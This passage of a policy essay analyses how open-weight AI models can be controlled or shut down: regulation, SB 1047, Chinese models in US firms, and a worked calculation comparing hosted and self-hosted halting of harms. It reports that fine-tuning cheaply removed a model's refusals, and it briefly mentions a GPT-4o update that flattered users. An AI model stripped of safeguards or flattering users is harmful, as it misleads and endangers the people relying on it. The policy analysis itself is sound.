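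People who modify a model can legally become its provider, but only if they change it a lot. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a rough threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report found that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This arguably changes the model's systemic risk a great deal, but by the Commission's measure the person who did it would not be a provider.

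National authorities have a separate power over AI systems in use. If a European company builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model, and the tool breaks the EU AI Act's rules and endangers people, the authority can order the company to correct the tool or take it out of service. The authority can enforce this even if the company runs a downloaded copy of the model, because it knows where the company is. The power is of little use against an anonymous operator in another country.

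### Orders against people who hold a copy

Courts and regulators can order the deletion of any copy whose holder they can identify. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. The order worked because Everalbum was a known company that would face penalties for disobeying. If Everalbum had already published the weights, the same order would have removed the company's copies but not the ones other people had downloaded.

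Governments can also make it a crime to possess certain models. In February 2025 the British government proposed prison sentences of up to five years for possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Police can enforce such a law without a developer's cooperation, and they can charge someone who has the tool without proving which images it made, but they still have to find that person. This approach also suits tools with one obvious criminal purpose much better than a general model such as GLM-5.3, which a bank may be using to repair its software.

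A wider American ban on publishing model weights might violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might well rule differently on weights, since no one can read them as programmers read code, but the government should expect a lawsuit if it bans their publication.

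### California's shutdown bill

California came close to requiring an off switch for some AI models in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of these models promptly.

Open-source developers had worried that the shutdown requirement would make it impossible to publish weights, since nobody can shut down strangers' copies. Wiener narrowed it, so that in the final text a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and shutting down any copies and modified versions the developer controlled. A company could therefore have published its weights and still met the requirement, as long as it could switch off its own servers. The requirement would not have covered copies held by other people, which are the ones critics of open weights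 worry about most.

Two other parts of the bill mattered more for open weights. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That rule would have applied before publication, when the developer could still keep the weights private. The bill would also have required companies running large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. This requirement came closer to providing a way to shut down copies outside the developer's control, but it would have missed anyone who needed only a few processors.

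Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The memory calculations strengthen his objection somewhat, since smaller models are also the ones people can run without anyone's help. A year later California adopted a milder law, SB 53, which makes leading developers disclose how they manage risks but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

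The remaining option is to prevent a dangerous release, and governments are not well prepared to do that. Public bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised release restrictions as one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them.

### Chinese models in American companies

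Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American and European regulators have no direct authority. Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, but it still published GLM-5.3, and Americans can download the model. As of October 2026, the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models and was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

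The joint House report, published on 20 November by the Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, would extend this approach. It compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Their best example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

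The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to switching, because replacing a model doesn't require anyone to work on phone masts. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to a different model almost immediately.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the main ones include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. The report also recommends that the government support American open-weight models, to give companies an alternative to both expensive American models and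 cheap Chinese ones.

A bill of materials would help companies find a faulty model in their products, whatever country the model came from, much as they check for a vulnerable version of Log4j. Someone would have to make sure the records are accurate, but a company that wants the fault fixed has no reason to falsify them.

The recommendation to bar Chinese models is a poor answer to the report's own worries about hackers using GLM-5.3. A rule for federal contractors might protect agencies from a model with hidden faults, but it wouldn't apply to a foreign criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3. The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences seem more likely to help.

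China's government has more power over future releases than Washington does. Its main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the model behind them is open or closed, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it stopped new releases, the supply of strong open-weight models would shrink considerably, but anyone who had saved GLM-5.3 could still use it.

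### The burden on lawful users

Critics object that all these controls fall hardest on people who obey them. A company will remove a banned model because it has a reputation to protect and lawyers telling it to comply, while a criminal will ignore the ban. Checks on customers also burden lawful users. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, 100 of them criminals, and its checks turn away 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It would refuse 90 criminals and 999 lawful customers. Some of the refused criminals would then find another host or buy their own hardware.

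The best real example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the defenders turned to GLM-5.2 because of American models' safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to help other security teams do the same. Under the House chairmen's proposal, a contractor defending a federal agency's network would probably need a waiver to follow that guide with GLM, and waiting for one could delay its response to a break-in. An American model of similar quality that refused as few requests would solve the contractor's problem, but it would be just as useful to an attacker.

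Some controls are still worthwhile despite this objection. Showing identification once to use a powerful hosted model is a small burden for most businesses, and a rule that inconveniences many people can still be worth having if it prevents serious enough harm. But a control's value also depends on how many of the people it is meant to stop will bother to get around it. Somebody who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate may well give up when the models disappear from the websites he knows, while a ransomware gang can afford two Sparks to run a model locally.

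## A worked comparison of local and central control

Local and central control stop different kinds of harm, so which one stops more depends on how common each kind is. A simple calculation can show how much the answer depends on this. All its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values, though the evidence makes some of the numbers more plausible than others. The calculation is mainly useful for finding out which numbers matter.

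### The formula

The chance that somebody halts a harm is the product of three chances:

chance of a halt = notice × willingness × reach

Notice is the chance that whoever controls the AI learns of the harm in time. Willingness is the chance that they decide to act once they have noticed, and reach is the chance that they can then stop the copies responsible. The chance of stopping the harm is the product of all three, so it is low if any one of them is low. Someone who always notices in time and can always stop the copies, but acts only one time in ten, stops a tenth of the harms.

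Suppose operators notice 90% of the accidents their own agents cause, try to stop 95% of those, and succeed in 98% of their attempts. Their score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84. Suppose a provider notices 70% of the harm involving its model, acts on 80% of what it notices, and can always reach its own servers. Its score is 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.56. The 1 for reach is slightly too high, since OpenAI found a stray version of its July models days after staff reported shutting them all down.

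### Three kinds of harm

An accident is harm that the operator doesn't want, such as the loss of Summer Yue's email. Self-hosters have to stop their own accidents, and they succeed 84% of the time. With a hosted model, an accident continues only if both the customer and the provider fail to stop the agent. If their failures are independent, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.16 × 0.44 = 0.93.

In deliberate misuse the operator wants the harm to happen, so willingness is zero and so is the score. A provider can still cut off 56% of the misusers on its service. If half of those carry on with another model, it really halts only 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 of the misuse. (This is where preventing a restart, the last step of a halt, enters the calculation.)

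A provider can also cause harm itself, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Self-hosters who install a bad new version can go back to the old one, so they score 0.84 again. Hosted customers can complain or leave, but otherwise they have to wait for the provider to notice and correct its mistake, so they score 0.30, which is the least certain guess in this comparison.

| Kind of harm | Chance of a halt if self-hosted | Chance of a halt if hosted |
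|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Deliberate misuse | 0 | 0.28 |
| Harm caused by the provider | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Let *a*, *m* and *p* be the shares of accidents, misuse and provider-caused harm, which add up to 1. If everybody self-hosted, people would halt 0.84*a* + 0.84*p* of all harms. If everybody used hosted models, they would halt 0.93*a* + 0.28*m* + 0.30*p*. Self-hosting therefore halts more only if

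0.54*p* > 0.09*a* + 0.28*m*

With these numbers, accidents affect the comparison surprisingly little, because most operators can stop their own accidents whether the model runs locally or on a provider's servers. One case of provider-caused harm counts for self-hosting about as much as two cases of misuse or six accidents count against it.

Suppose 60% of harms are accidents, 20% are misuse and 20% come from providers. The left side is 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108, and the right side is 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.110. Self-hosting stops 67.2% of harms and hosting stops 67.4%, so the two are almost equal.

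### Changing the assumptions

Small changes break the tie in either direction. In the first two variations below, provider-caused harm stays at 20% and accidents make up the rest.

| Assumption | Halted if self-hosted | Halted if hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| Misuse is 10% of harms | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| Misuse is 30% of harms | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| No misuser switches to another model | 67.2% | 73.0% |
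| 90% of misusers switch | 67.2% | 62.9% |

How many misusers switch to another model after a provider cuts them off matters more than a moderate change in the amount of misuse. With the starting shares, self-hosting does better than central control once more than about 52% of those misusers switch.

Police operations against DDoS-for-hire sites give some idea of how such switching works. These sites sell attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues studied two waves of takedowns that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two days. The new sites got 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals. The first wave also cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20–40%, but this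 effect lasted at most about six weeks.

The right number for substitution therefore depends on when one measures it. A week after a provider bans a group of criminals, most may still be looking for a replacement, but two months later nearly all may have one. A temporary halt can still help if it gives victims time to repair their systems, but the formula treats each harm as either halted or not.

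### When some harms are much worse than others

The comparison so far gives a deleted inbox the same weight as an attack on a hospital. We can account for severity by multiplying each share by the average damage that kind of harm does. If an average case of misuse does ten times as much damage as an accident or a provider's mistake, the right side of the inequality rises from 0.110 to 0.614, which favors hosting by a wide margin.

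A single catastrophe can have this effect even if nearly all misuse is minor. Suppose one misuse case in 1,000 does as much damage as 10,000 accidents. Averaged over all misuse cases, that adds the damage of ten accidents per case, which again puts hosting far ahead. People capable of causing a catastrophe are probably the best at finding another model, so a provider would stop fewer of them. But even if 95% of them switched models, the comparison would be 0.108 against about 0.166, still in favour of hosting.

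*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. On these estimates, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

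The experts also estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the yearly risk would be 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of precautions. The package required leading models to have closed weights and resist jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The survey summary doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of screening, which would work whichever model someone used. These estimates are also guesses about an event that has never happened, though they are better informed than the numbers in the formula.

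Provider-caused harm can also be severe. A faulty update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, and a government that seized control of a central switch could do lasting political damage. If provider-caused harm were ten times as damaging as an accident or a case of misuse, the left side would be 1.08 against 0.110 on the right, and self-hosting would clearly be the better choice. Someone who thinks such a government takeover is about as likely and as bad as an engineered epidemic will reasonably weigh the two kinds of control differently from someone who doesn't.

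### Weak points in the calculation

The score of 0.93 for hosted accidents assumes that the customer and the provider fail independently, which may not be true. If the provider catches only accidents that the customer would have caught anyway, the score falls to 0.84 and hosting has no advantage in accidents. If the provider catches every accident that the customer misses, the score rises to 1. In the starting case, self-hosting scores higher overall if the figure is 0.84 and hosting scores higher if it is 1, so changing this assumption alone can change the result.

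Adding a second safeguard can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one error can defeat several guards at once, guards may slack off because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulations of a simple security system supported two of the three.

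Customers who use hosted AI agents could plausibly become less watchful. Suppose they trust the provider to watch their agents, and so notice only 60% of accidents instead of 90%. Their own score falls to 0.56. Together, they and the provider then stop 81% of accidents, fewer than a careful self-hoster stops alone.

The assumed 70% chance that a provider notices is probably too high for accidents. A provider can recognise a request to write ransomware, but an agent that deletes email by mistake looks much like one that deletes email on request. If providers noticed only 20% of accidents, a customer and provider together would halt about 87% of them. Self-hosting would then come out ahead in the starting case, by 0.108 to 0.074.

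Wrongful halts also do damage, which the formula omits. In the starting case, one wrongful halt for every 50 harms, each a tenth as damaging as an average harm, would cancel hosting's tiny lead. The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 may have been such a mistake, and it affected every customer. An operator who halts a harmless agent by mistake interrupts only their own work.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the calculation compares the share of harms that people halt, not the amount of harm that remains. If hosted models led to 100 harms and self-hosted ones to 120, people would fail to halt about 33 of the hosted harms and 39 of the self-hosted ones, although the percentages are nearly equal. Self-hosted models could easily lead to more harms, since a hosted model's filters prevent some misuse before anyone has to halt it. They could also lead to fewer, because self-hosters who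 test a new version before installing it will avoid some of a developer's mistakes.

### One user's choice and a developer's decision

The inequality compares everybody self-hosting with nobody self-hosting, a choice no one faces. A hospital deciding whether to run GLM-5.3 on its own computers can leave misuse out of the calculation, because it doesn't plan to commit crimes and criminals already have copies. The popularity of open-weight models may encourage developers to publish more of them, but one hospital adds very little to that. With *m* at zero, self-hosting halts more of the hospital's own harms if 0.54*p* > 0.09*a*, meaning that provider-caused harm is more than a sixth as common as accidents. On these numbers, many careful organisations should probably self-host, provided they have staff who can run the system well.

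A developer's decision to publish weights affects everyone, and the developer can't control who downloads them. Most lawful users may well stay with a hosted model because it is convenient, while misusers have an obvious reason to leave. If a fifth of lawful users and every misuser self-host after a release, the share of harms that people halt in the starting case falls from 67.4% to 62.9%. Even if every lawful user switched, the share would be 67.2%, still below the original share. A hospital can therefore use these numbers to justify downloading a model, even though they count against the developer's decision to publish it.

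A release may still do more good than harm, since the formula leaves out a model's benefits, including its use for defense. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) tries to include these benefits in a mathematical model that compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere, so the result depends on how quickly each group can find a substitute.

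If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, the probability that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so a release would help a larger share of the defenders. But casual misusers usually have few other ways to get a comparable model, so nearly all of them would gain from a release. Commey concludes that slower access for defenders is not a sufficient reason to release a model.

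He also shows that a head start can achieve little. If defenders take two years on average to put a model to use and attackers find a substitute in three months, a year of exclusive access gives defenders only an 11% chance of having working protection before attackers catch up.

Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the range of assumptions, and in 32.3% when he widened it. Commey calls his values illustrative, and this sensitivity to the range of assumptions is a good reason not to treat the main results as a verdict in favour of release.

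A developer also has a reason to wait that a user doesn't, because published weights can't be recalled, whereas a hospital that regrets self-hosting can go back to a hosted model. If a developer sees an 80% chance that publishing a model would do 10 units of good and a 20% chance that it would do 20 units of harm, publishing at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units on average. If three months of hosted use would reveal which case is true, at a loss of 1 unit, the developer could publish only in the good case and expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Developers learn much less than that from real trials, but waiting can be worthwhile even when immediate release looks beneficial.

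### When an equally capable model is already public

An earlier open-weight release changes all these comparisons because misusers whom a provider cuts off can switch to the released model. Suppose that model is of the same quality and 95% of them switch. The provider then halts only 0.56 × 0.05 = 0.028 of misuse, a tenth of its earlier score. In the starting case, self-hosting now scores higher, by 0.108 to 0.060.

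When an equivalent open-weight model is already public, a developer who publishes a second one gives up very little central control over misuse. The release may not add much independence for users either, because anyone who wants to self-host can already use the first model. People on both sides of the argument tend to forget one of these two effects.

Commey works through the case of a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding another model doesn't weaken that state, but it may deprive defenders of a tool. Release is then better if

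yearly defensive gain + other yearly benefits − yearly cost of added casual misuse > discount rate × one-time cost of release

The one-time cost covers lasting losses from being unable to withdraw the model. At the 35% discount rate in Commey's main example, net gains would have to exceed 35 units a year to outweigh a one-time cost of 100 units. Controlled access can still be the better policy here, because people who lack the state's resources might misuse the new release.

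Much depends on whether the public model is equivalent for the task. GLM-5.2 could replace Fable much better for answering science questions than for writing exploits. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that a second model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if misusers know about the first one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Accidents differ from misuse because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people as more people use it, however many similar chatbots exist.

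OpenAI also considered earlier releases when it assessed gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss without a web browser. The researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss would add minimal risk. However, they had not trained the other models for misuse, so they probably underestimated what people misusing those models could already do.

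Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, helped establish this kind of comparison for open-weight models, but found too little research to say how much risk such models added. The result also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options, the technology of 2023 and the riskiest model already available. With the second, small increases can build up unnoticed. For example, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% together raise it by 63%.

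Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway. Developers whose models each add little to an existing danger are in a similar position, though their models, unlike the mines, may also help people defend themselves.

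The first open-weight release at a new level of capability therefore matters most. After it, a misuser banned by a provider can download a replacement the same day, whereas before it the ban might have stopped them for months. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. But a release can greatly reduce central control even if the model doesn't surpass the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 trailed the leading hosted models when Z.ai published it, yet it gave attackers abilities they could previously get only from models that somebody could switch off.
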